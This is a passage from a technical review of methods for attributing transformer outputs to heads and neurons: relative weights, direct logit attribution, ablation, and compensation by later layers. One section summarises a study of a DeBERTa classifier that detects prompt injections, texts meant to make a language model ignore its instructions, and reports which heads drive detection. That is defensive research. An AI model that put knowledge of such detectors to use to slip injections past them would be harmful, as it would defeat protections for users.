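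That method has a different bias. Averaged over all possible targets, it gives larger shares to predictors that the others can almost reproduce. Chang and Chen (2026) proved in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* that a predictor's average share depends only on the total of its row in the table that carries shares from the stand-ins back to the predictors. In one example with ten predictors, one predictor's row in Green and colleagues' table added up to 2.58 instead of 1, so it would get 26% of the explained variance on average instead of 10%. The rows for relative weights always add up to 1, so every predictor gets the same average share, as it does with dominance weights.

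Chang and Chen's correction uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the columns and rows of the table until every row and column sums to 1. They repeated the 2025 simulations and found that the corrected method usually beat relative weights if the largest eigenvalue exceeded about 0.9√p under mild multicollinearity, or about 1.5√p under severe multicollinearity. Below these thresholds, relative weights did as well or better. The simulations had at most ten predictors, and Chang and Chen present the thresholds as rough guides.

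They also derived exact formulas for predictors that all have the same correlation with each other. Every method then moves each stand-in's share a fixed fraction of the way towards the average. With three predictors and a correlation of 0.9, relative weights keep 39% of each share's difference from the average, the benchmark keeps 53%, and the method of Green and colleagues keeps 68%. For 1,024 contributions with a correlation of 0.2, the formulas give 82% for relative weights and more than 99% for the benchmark. Even modest correlations can therefore make the shares noticeably more equal if there are enough heads.

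### Nearly collinear contributions

Real data show what happens to near-duplicates. Shabuz and Garthwaite analysed US employment from 1947 to 1962 using four predictors, two of which, gross national product (GNP) and its price index, have a correlation of 0.992. The table adds covariance shares, calculated from the same data, to their figures:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Covariance share | CAR | Relative weight | Dominance weight |
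|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP price index | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| GNP | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.411 |
| unemployment | −0.227 | −0.114 | 0.023 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| armed forces | −0.109 | −0.050 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.081 |

Relative weights match the dominance weights almost perfectly, and they also give nearly equal credit to two predictors whose coefficients differ by a factor of almost six. Giving them nearly equal credit is a sensible precaution with only 16 years of data. For a network's fixed sum, however, relative weights have the same main defect as dominance weights, because they also use only correlations.

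The stand-ins for such pairs also drift far from their originals. For two predictors, the correlation between each one and its own stand-in is

√[(1 + √(1 − ρ²)) / 2]

Each predictor's correlation with its own stand-in is 0.97 when the correlation ρ between the two predictors is 0.5, but only 0.75 when ρ is 0.992. In the second case, each predictor's correlation with the other's stand-in is 0.66. As ρ approaches 1, both correlations approach 0.71, so each stand-in comes to represent the two predictors equally.

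With more predictors, a stand-in can drift much further from its predictor. If p predictors are equally correlated, each one's correlation with its stand-in falls towards 1/√p as the predictors become identical. For 1,024 heads, that limit is 0.03, but if the correlation between heads were 0.2, each head's correlation with its stand-in would still be 0.91. A stand-in is therefore a fair substitute for a head that overlaps moderately with the others, but a poor substitute for one in a large group of near-copies.

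Near-collinearity also magnifies errors. If two contributions have a correlation of 0.99, their correlation matrix R has an eigenvalue of 0.01, so R^(−1/2) multiplies the difference between the standardised contributions by 10, along with any sampling error in that difference.

### Cost and vector-valued totals

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so R has 1,024 rows and columns, and an ordinary computer can find its square root in seconds. This speed is less of an advantage than it was in 2000. Shabuz and Garthwaite's simulations suggest that about 500 random orders approximate dominance weights well, and Bell and colleagues' sampling method can handle problems of this size. Relative weights are still useful for repeated calculations, such as finding separate weights for every layer and every kind of text.

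LeBreton and Tonidandel extended relative weights to several targets in 2008. The stand-ins depend only on the predictors, so the same ones work for every target. The extension suits predictors that are single numbers, such as neuron activations, but a head's contribution is a vector. The simplest solution is to treat every coordinate of every state as a separate observation. Each head's outputs then form one long column, and the summed outputs form another.

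Each stand-in is then a weighted sum of all the heads' outputs. No component of the network produces this sum, so researchers can't test a stand-in's share by removing a component.

### More contributions than dimensions

The formula for Z fails if there are more contributions than independent observations. For the three vectors a = (6, 1), b = (−5, 1) and c = (1, 2), with the two coordinates as observations and cosines in place of correlations, R has an eigenvalue of zero, so R^(−1/2) does not exist. Geometrically, a plane cannot contain three mutually perpendicular stand-ins. The formula also fails for the tokens in a single head of Llama 3.1 8B if there are more than 128 of them.

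A pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues, still produces numbers. But they can't be interpreted as intended, because the stand-ins for a and b are strongly correlated, with a cosine of −0.86.

Zuber and Strimmer use shrinkage when observations are scarce, which pulls the estimated correlations towards zero. This makes every eigenvalue positive, so R^(−1/2) exists. The next table shows the effect of shrinking the cosines between the three vectors while leaving their cosines with the total unchanged:

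| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dominance weights | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1 |
| relative weights, pseudo-inverse | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1 |
| relative weights, cosines shrunk by 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| relative weights, cosines shrunk to zero | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

Shrinkage makes the calculation possible, but here it doesn't bring the result closer to the dominance weights, and the shares no longer add up exactly to R². In the last row, each stand-in is the original vector, and its weight is the R² from that vector alone. Shrinkage keeps the stand-ins closer to the original vectors by letting them stay correlated, so the researcher has to choose how much correlation to accept.

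Shrinkage has worked well for a different task, identifying which of many predictors affect a target. Zuber and Strimmer simulated 40 predictors, ten of which affected the target and had correlations of 0.9 with each other. With only 20 observations, their CAR scores found an average of 6.4 of the ten and wrongly included 2.7 others. The elastic net, a regression method that penalises large coefficients, found 5.6 and wrongly included 6.2. In a network's sum, though, every contribution has a coefficient of 1, so there are no irrelevant predictors to exclude.

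## Projection onto the direction a later step reads

Covariance shares, dominance weights and relative weights all divide up the summed output o, but later steps in the network use the state only through its dot products with weight vectors. Each later neuron has its own vector of input weights, and each possible output word has a weight vector too. Each vector defines a reading direction r. A contribution v changes the dot product by v·r, so any part of v perpendicular to r has no effect on it, and the effects of all the contributions add up to o·r.

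In the running example, the effects depend heavily on the direction:

| Contribution | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) | Along (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (6, 1) | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| b = (−5, 1) | −5 | 1 | −6 |
| c = (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| summed output o | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Vector a has the largest effect along (1, 0) but ties for the smallest along (0, 1). Vector b lowers the first result and raises the second. The ranking of the contributions therefore depends on which direction the later step reads. The last column uses o itself as the reading direction, and dividing its entries by 20 gives the projection shares. Those shares are the right measure for a later step that reads the state along o.

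### Direct logit attribution

At the end of the network, the readers are the output words. The score of a word w, called its logit, is the dot product of the normalised final state with a learned vector u_w. If the final normalisation is RMSNorm with learned weights γ, and s is its frozen divisor, then

logit(w) = Σᵢ vᵢ·d_w, where d_w = γ ⊙ u_w / s

Each contribution thus has an exact signed share of the logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. An attention head's term splits into one term per earlier token, αᵢⱼ(ṽⱼ·d_w). *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these terms over stretches of the prompt to compare how much each of two sources of text contributes to the next word.

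Adding the same number to every logit leaves the word probabilities unchanged, so a logit is informative only relative to the others. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) therefore subtract the average of all the word vectors from u_w. To explain why a model chose one word over another, researchers use the difference between the two words' vectors. Ferrando and colleagues did this to explain why GPT-2 wrote "has" rather than "have".

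Suppose the reading directions of two words are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products of a, b and c with the difference, (1, −1), are 5, −6 and −1, which add up to −2. The second word therefore scores 2 higher than the first, mainly because of b. The contribution b has its large effect by lowering the first word's score, and it adds less to the second word's score than c does.

Signed scores can show what a head does as well as the size of its effect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied direct logit attribution to a model that solves number puzzles with rows, columns and boxes. One head lowered the scores of digits already present in a column and slightly raised the scores of those digits in neighbouring columns. Mean-ablating a head that covers columns 4 to 6 (replacing its output with its average) changed the targeted scores by 1.43 and the control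 scores by only −0.17, which supports this interpretation.

### Finding the heads that supply an answer

Where a head attends does not determine what it contributes. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that find an answer in a long text when the question shares no words with the relevant sentence. In their illustration, the answer is the name Yuki and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to Yuki's score, while the other has a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

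Their method ranks heads by adding up each head's contributions to the answer's logit from the tokens of the relevant sentence, then subtracting its contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same number of tokens. To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the top heads' queries with averages and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to 50 heads lowered the match from 0.401 to 0.000. Doing it to 50 heads chosen by an older method, which looks for heads that attend to the same word the model produces, lowered the match to 0.292.

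The two methods differ in more than the projection, so Gema and colleagues also tried their own formula with attention weights alone. That version reached 0.148 in Qwen3-8B. The projection also did clearly better in two of the other five models and about equally well in two. Attention alone did better in Gemma-3-27B, where the match after changing 20 heads was 0.118, compared with 0.369 with the projection.

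The top heads were specific to finding information in the text, since disabling them left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts close to normal. This helps answer a possible objection that the test is circular because disabling heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues reply instead that disabling the heads with the most negative scores did no harm, although those heads also make large contributions to the answer's logit. Their reply is weaker because a head can get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit from within the relevant sentence, and disabling such a head should help if it does anything.

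### Neurons and heads as readers

The same arithmetic applies inside the network. A neuron in a later MLP takes the dot product of the normalised state and its input weights, so with the normalisation divisor held fixed, each earlier contribution has an exact share of the neuron's input. In an attention head, holding either the query or the key fixed gives a reading direction for the state that supplies the other.

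Chen and colleagues used these shares to trace a known mechanism in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a short text that names two people and breaks off as one of them, named for a second time, hands something over. The right continuation is the recipient's name, which has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that certain heads copy a name to the output, and that other heads steer them away from the repeated name by changing their queries. Over 100 prompts, the steering heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads that contribute to those queries, but only 10 among those that contribute to the keys. The keys come from the states of other tokens, so this compares heads rather than single vectors. It still shows that earlier heads can rank differently for a later head's queries than for its keys.

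Thousands of later steps usually read a component's output, so Chen and colleagues also use a measure that covers them together. For each later MLP, they multiply the contribution by the whole matrix of input weights and take the length of the result. For each later head, they calculate what the contribution adds to the attention score at every position and take the standard deviation over positions. They use the standard deviation because it ignores any constant added to every score, which would not change the attention weights.

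The totals were tested by subtracting one component's vector from the input of all later attention layers, or all later MLPs, and recording the rise in perplexity. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within layers between the totals and the rise in perplexity ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Vector length may explain part of this correlation, since a longer vector tends to have both a higher total and a larger effect when subtracted.

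### Links between neurons

To find which neurons drive which across many texts, Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, combined the reading direction with variance. An earlier neuron k contributes a fixed output vector u_k multiplied by its activation c_k. If w is the list of input weights of a later neuron and Z is the divisor, then the later neuron's input is

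z = Σ c_k (w·u_k) / Z + constant

Only c_k and Z vary between texts, so the variance of each term is

relevance = (w·u_k)² Var(c_k / Z)

The variance needs to be estimated only once for each earlier neuron, and the dot product can be computed directly from the model's weights. The result is variance along a direction that the network demonstrably uses, unlike the variance that Salfati found to be a poor guide in GPT-2.

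The formula leaves out the covariances between earlier neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, with variance 1, and their dot products with w are 6 and −5. Their relevances are 36 and 25, but together they add only 1 to the variance along w. A third, independent neuron with the same variance and a dot product of 2 has a relevance of 4, although it adds four times as much variance as the pair. The three neurons' covariance shares along w are 1.2, −1 and 0.8, which add up to 1.

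Relevance instead measures the effect of replacing one contribution with its average. The mean square of the resulting change in the later neuron's input is almost exactly the relevance. Relevance is therefore a measure of displacement, like length, but along one reading direction and after centring. It rightly ranks both members of the pair high, because replacing only one of them would change z a great deal.

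Knittel and Pfister tested this kind of replacement. For each neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they kept only the most relevant contributions and replaced the others with their averages. They measured how well the result predicted when the neuron was active using the AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Keeping the most relevant 5% of contributions gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers, while keeping a random 25% gave about 0.7 to 0.86.

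Ranking by the dot product alone was nearly as good as the combined ranking in three of the GPT-2 models, while ranking by variance alone was much worse in all five. When the researchers applied the selections in every layer at once, errors built up. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, the advantage over ranking by variance alone lasted until the share of contributions kept fell to between 10% and 5%. In Qwen, it disappeared earlier, between 25% and 15%.

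Ranking neurons by dot product alone can fail, because a large dot product shows only that a neuron could affect the decision, not that it does. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small transformer to sort elliptic curves into two classes. Konda ranked 512 neurons by the dot product of their output vectors with the direction that separates the classes. The top five neurons together had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, because their activations did not distinguish the classes. The top 20 reached 0.956, while a newly fitted classifier using the 20 most discriminating neurons reached 0.992.

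### Alignment in a component's own space

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, argue that measuring alignment after a head's output matrix W has expanded its short vector to full width adds noise. They convert the reading direction into the head's own space instead. To get a direction t that separates two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", they run each word through the model by itself and subtract one final state from the other. They then run two contrasting prompts and record the difference x in the head's short vector. Leaving aside a division by the length of t, the score is

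(Wᵀt)·x = t·(Wx)

The right-hand side is the ordinary projection in the full space, so working in the head's own space gives the same number and can't remove any noise from it. This equality explains why the scores still add up to the total projection. The choice of space would matter only for a measure such as the cosine, because W can change the angle between two vectors.

The choice of t and the use of differences between prompts set the method apart. Saurez and colleagues also calculate what share of a later head's query, key and value differences each earlier component supplies. Like projection shares, these shares add up to 1 and can be negative. The researchers combine them using Shapley values for the three inputs, which takes only eight runs of a head, and pass the importance backwards through the network.

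They compared the method with gradient-based ones in 11 combinations of model and task, measuring how far the selected part of the network departed from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match. Their method scored between 0.01 and 0.13. The stronger gradient method did better every time, scoring between 0.00 and 0.05. The differences were often small, which is respectable for a method that needs no gradients and considers only the last token of each prompt.

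### Multiplying the projection by an ALTI share

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined projection with nearness to the summed output. They studied a DeBERTa model with 12 layers that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. The influence score of a head is

influence = (w·H) × C × α

Here H is the head's output and w is the direction that separates the "injection" class from the "benign" class. C is the head's ALTI share within its layer, and α is the layer's share among all layers. Bouger and colleagues argue that a head matters only if it contributes substantially to the state and pushes it towards one of the classes.

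But the projection w·H already depends on the size of H, so the product counts size twice. The scores also no longer add up to the logit. In the running example, ALTI assigns shares of 0 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. The influence scores along the direction (1, 0) are therefore 0, 0 and 1, although the actual effects are 6, −5 and 1.

Bouger and colleagues tested the score on 30,000 prompts, one third of them attacks. They removed the six heads that ranked highest for correctly detected attacks, then the six that ranked highest for correctly accepted benign prompts. They compared three ways of ranking. F1 combines the fraction of attacks detected with the fraction of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1:

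| Heads selected for | Ranked by | Loss in F1 | Attacks no longer detected | Benign prompts no longer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attacks | influence score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| attacks | projection only | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| attacks | ALTI share only | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| benign prompts | influence score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| benign prompts | projection only | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| benign prompts | ALTI share only | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

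A negative number in the last column means that the model accepted more benign prompts than before. If a larger loss in F1 is better, the influence score did best for attacks and projection alone did best for benign prompts. But F1 is the wrong test for the second group, because removing heads that support the benign class should make the model accept fewer benign prompts. It accepted at most 9 fewer out of about 20,000. All three rankings instead picked heads that helped to detect attacks. The comparison also includes no random heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the F1 loss of 0.007 to 0.015 comes from the choice of heads.

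### Early layers and indirect effects

Bouger and colleagues say their main limitation is that they project the output of early layers onto a direction from the end of the network. Early layers may represent the same information in other directions, which later layers convert. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) goes further, arguing that if a component acts mainly through later ones, projecting its output onto the vocabulary measures a side effect, and the resulting interpretation is an illusion. The projection also misses the effect that many components have by changing where later heads attend.

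The running example shows how large an indirect effect can be. Suppose a word's reading direction is (0, 1), and a later head takes half of the first coordinate and adds it to the second:

| Contribution | Direct effect | Effect through the later head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| c | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| sum | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Direct logit attribution ranks c first and gives b a positive contribution. Including the indirect path ranks a first and makes b's contribution negative. The totals equal the vectors' dot products with (0.5, 1), so with attention weights frozen, a path through later heads only changes the reading direction. The decompiling study recommends including this path by applying the later head's matrices before projecting onto the words.

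A tuned lens is a more general correction. For each layer, researchers train a linear map (plus a constant) that predicts the model's final scores from the state at that layer, then use it to convert the reading direction. Gema and colleagues tried this on Gemma-3-27B, where attention alone had done better. Most of the high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but the ranking now included two heads in layer 11 that the direct projection had missed. The corrected ranking closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but its top heads mattered less than those of the uncorrected ranking. A linear map also can't capture how the nonlinear part of a later MLP changes a contribution.

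To include such paths, the researchers swapped single heads' activations between two versions of a prompt in two models. Only two of the ten heads with the largest effects were also in the top ten by projection in Qwen3-8B, and only three were in Gemma-3-12B. Both methods mostly selected heads in late layers, so projection located the right region but missed most of the individual heads. The swapping test is also imperfect, because other heads can compensate for a change to one.

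Projection can also consistently credit components that have little to do with the task. In GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues compared the name-completion prompts with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Heads in layers 2 to 6 that earlier work had linked to the task appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the prompts without a repeated name. Components in layer 0 appeared about as often in both sets. Comparing prompts in this way helps separate task-specific components from those that contribute regardless of the task, but it requires a suitable control prompt, which some tasks don't have.

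### Erasure by later layers

A contribution may no longer be in the state by the time a later step reads it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components clear out old information to make room in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output h remains in a later state x by

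projection ratio = x·h / |h|²

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's eight attention heads. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 91% of that head's output. When the researchers removed the output from the six heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to the output rather than opposing it by chance.

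Direct logit attribution still gives the first head full credit when a later head erases most of its output. Suppose a later head removes 90% of the vector a by adding (−5.4, −0.9). Along (1, 0), a still scores 6 and the later head scores −5.4, although a's net effect is only 0.6. In the real model, the first head's score had a correlation of −0.70 with the score of the erasing heads' response to it, and that response cancelled about 61% of the first head's score on average.

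Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts for which the first head's score was misleading. One describes something that is either on the top or the "bottom" of a cupboard, and the head appeared to favour "bottom". But its score hardly changed when the researchers fed the head any of 300 unrelated texts, while the scores of other important heads changed a lot. The first head's apparent support for "bottom" therefore does not depend on the prompt, which is a separate problem from erasure.

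With erasure, the scores of the first head and the erasing heads still add up to the right total, so the error comes from interpreting one score alone. A researcher can measure the erasing response by running the later heads with and without the first head's output, then add that response to the first head's score. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that constant scores average out, and also swapping activations. They studied only one head in a small model. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers often oppose each other, which suggests that some erasure may occur in larger models too. However, opposition on average doesn't show that one layer removes a particular contribution of another.

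### Effects through the normalisation scale

Some neurons influence the output almost entirely through the divisor, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have long output vectors but change all the words' scores by nearly the same amount, so their direct effect on the choice of word is close to zero. But they lengthen the state, which increases the divisor and shrinks the differences between all the scores, making the model less confident. Replacing the activation of any of the three with its average made the original model's predictions worse, but had no effect in a version retrained to work without normalisation.

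## The effect of removing a contribution

The measures described so far use vectors recorded in ordinary runs. In ablation, researchers remove the contribution, rerun the rest of the network and measure what changes. They mostly use ablation to test other measures, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did for the projection share and Bouger and colleagues did for their influence score. But the change is itself a measure of size, and it includes effects that a projection leaves out, such as those through later layers and the normalisation divisor. The drawback is that the result also depends on what replaces the contribution, which other contributions are still present, and how later layers respond.

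### What counts as absence

Ablation methods differ in what they treat as the absence of a contribution. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with the zero vector, mean ablation with its average over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the vector that the same component produced on another, randomly chosen text.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters most for contributions that hardly vary. The constant contribution (4, 0) in the covariance example had a projection share of 0.8. Zero ablation removes it, while mean ablation leaves it unchanged.

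Mean ablation usually does less damage than zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two for cutting a model down to the components a task needs, and found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance. This is probably because zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. However, in Salfati's test on Mistral 7B, replacing the last MLP's output with its average did more damage than zeroing it.

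*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing a contribution. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make later components respond as if the text were different, or give them a combination of signals that no text produces. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant vector that harms the model's predictions least. No constant carries information about the particular input, so any damage from zero or mean ablation beyond that caused by the best constant must be spoofing.

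They tested this on GPT-2 Small with the name-completion task from the previous section. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods on this task therefore did not come from lost information. But the best constant is also biased, because it is chosen to suit the remaining components. It measures how well the network could perform with the best fixed substitute, which is closer to refitting than to simply removing the component.

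### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, use removal to measure how much each token contributes to another token's state within one layer. To score token j's contribution to token i, Value Zeroing takes four steps:

1. Run the model and record the layer's output for token i.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head of the layer, but keep its query and key, so that the attention weights don't change.
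3. Recompute the layer's output for token i, including the residual connection, both normalisations and the feed-forward network.
4. Take 1 minus the cosine between the new output and the old one.

Deleting token j from the layer's input instead would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Removal doesn't require dividing the feed-forward network's output among its inputs, so Value Zeroing can also include that network, which length and ALTI leave out.

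The method never removes the residual connection. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that the low context-mixing ratios Kobayashi and colleagues found are misleading, because the residual connection carries a vector that already contains context from earlier layers.

A test of Value Zeroing on BERT used 2,138 sentences in which a cue word determines a hidden word. In one sentence, the subject "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue word more weight than methods based on attention weights, vector length or the distance between vectors.

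Two further tests used rank correlations. The first compared the cue word's score in each layer with how well a classifier could read singular or plural from the hidden word's vector there. The second multiplied the scores through all layers, as ALTI does, and compared each word's total with the drop in the right answer's probability when that word was blanked out of the input. Each cell gives the result for the original BERT, then for a version fine-tuned on the task:

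| Method | Classifier test | Blank-out test |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| lengths, attention only | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| lengths, with residual connection and first normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing did best in both tests, but neither is decisive. BERT has only 12 layers, and the classifier improved steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth would do well in the first test. Gradient-based scores, which fall with depth, had correlations as low as −1.00. The second test removes words, which favours a method based on removal. Even a correlation of 0.31 is weak.

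### Removal when only direction matters

The cosine ignores length, which suits a network that normalises its states before using them. Applying the same score to the running example, with o = (2, 4), gives:

| Removed | What remains | 1 minus cosine |
|---|---|---|
| a = (6, 1) | (−4, 3) | 0.82 |
| b = (−5, 1) | (7, 3) | 0.24 |
| c = (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| a and b | (1, 2) | 0 |
| a and c | (−5, 1) | 1.26 |
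| b and c | (6, 1) | 0.41 |

Removing c has no effect because c is parallel to o, so the remaining sum points in the same direction. ALTI assigned all the credit to c, whose projection share is 0.5. These results are compatible because c supplies half of the output, and a and b together supply the other half in the same direction.

The table also shows that removing one contribution at a time can be misleading when contributions are correlated. Removing a or b alone changes the direction, but removing both does not change it, because each is needed mainly to cancel the other. When contributions are redundant, single removals instead understate their effect. If a and b are merged, the output consists of two identical vectors, each (1, 2). Removing either one scores zero, so both look useless, even though removing both leaves no output.

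### Removing pairs and larger sets

The interaction between two contributions is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For a and b it is 0 − 0.82 − 0.24 = −1.06. The negative sign means that removing one offsets the effect of removing the other. A positive interaction indicates redundancy.

Averaging each contribution's effect over all orders of removal takes every set into account. The calculation needs a convention for removing everything, because the zero vector has no direction. If removing everything counts as an effect of 1, as though the result were perpendicular to o, the average effects are 0.64 for a, −0.08 for b and 0.44 for c. They add to 1 and rank the contributions in the same order as the projection shares (0.8, −0.3 and 0.5). Now c gets substantial credit, because removing it matters when a or b has already been removed.

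In a real network, each set of contributions removed requires a separate run. Testing every pair of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 523,776 runs, and following a single removal order to the end takes 1,024. There is no shortcut like the one for squared length, where averaging the effects of joining first and joining last gives the exact average over all orders. Many of the runs also remove most of the network, which makes their results hard to interpret.

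Removing one chosen set first and then testing every other component takes less computation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* for the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Three heads normally copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had identified eight backup heads that copy it when those three are missing. The right name's lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing the three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

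Gong and colleagues score each remaining head by how much the effect of removing it grows after the main heads are removed. They prove that the change in a head's effect on the output scores equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those among three or more heads. The method needs two runs per candidate, plus two shared ones. It separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 when each head was removed alone. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The main limitation is that the researcher has to know which set to remove first.

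### Compensation by later layers

Redundancy of this kind is common in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers replace the layer's output and recompute the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removal can also disrupt later layers.

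The difference arose because, when the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the word's score, and late MLPs, which had been lowering that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the earlier explanation that models can compensate because of dropout could not account for this result.

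Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Part of it needs no response from any other component. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, so the normalisation divisor falls from S to S′ and every remaining contribution to the score grows:

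change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation lowered the divisor on every token tested, while resampling lowered it on 91%.

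The latest results suggest that compensation weakens as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided it into exact parts for the name-completion task:

loss at the output = removed contribution − weaker suppression − backup response − normalisation effect

The suppression comes from heads that lower the score of the word the model is about to predict. These heads have less to suppress once the heads that promote the name are removed. The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 of compensation. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51.

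To see which responses mattered, Gupta and colleagues also held some heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest of the six Pythia models they compared:

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| removed contribution | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| loss at the output | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| loss with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
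| loss with backup and suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the small model, removing heads that contributed 0.80 slightly improved the result, so a researcher relying on removal would conclude that these heads don't matter. In the large model, 68% of the removed contribution showed up as a loss. Holding its backup heads fixed raised the loss by 0.30, so they still helped. The net response may be small because changes in other heads cancel much of the backup heads' effect, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. The trend across model sizes is not perfectly smooth, and it comes from a single task with template sentences.

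### Backups or standing opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that compensate for a removed contribution already oppose it in the intact model, and that removal only ends this opposition. On this view, the components are not idle until something breaks, as the word "backup" suggests. To test this, the researchers asked four models whether statements were true and gradually varied the activations of the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, instead of deleting the signal.

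They describe the strength by a dose λ. If v is the activation they impose, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the true and false versions of a statement, and Δ is the other version's activation minus this version's, then

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A statement's normal activation has a dose of 1, the other version's activation has a dose of −1, and their midpoint has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true version and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation doesn't remove the signal from either version. It gives the true version a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and the false version a dose of 2, which doubles the signal. Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal on average, but its dose also varies between statements.

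The effects of most later components on the verdict changed almost linearly between doses of 1 and −1. An idle backup would have stayed at its resting level until the signal had fallen far enough. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at two others, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

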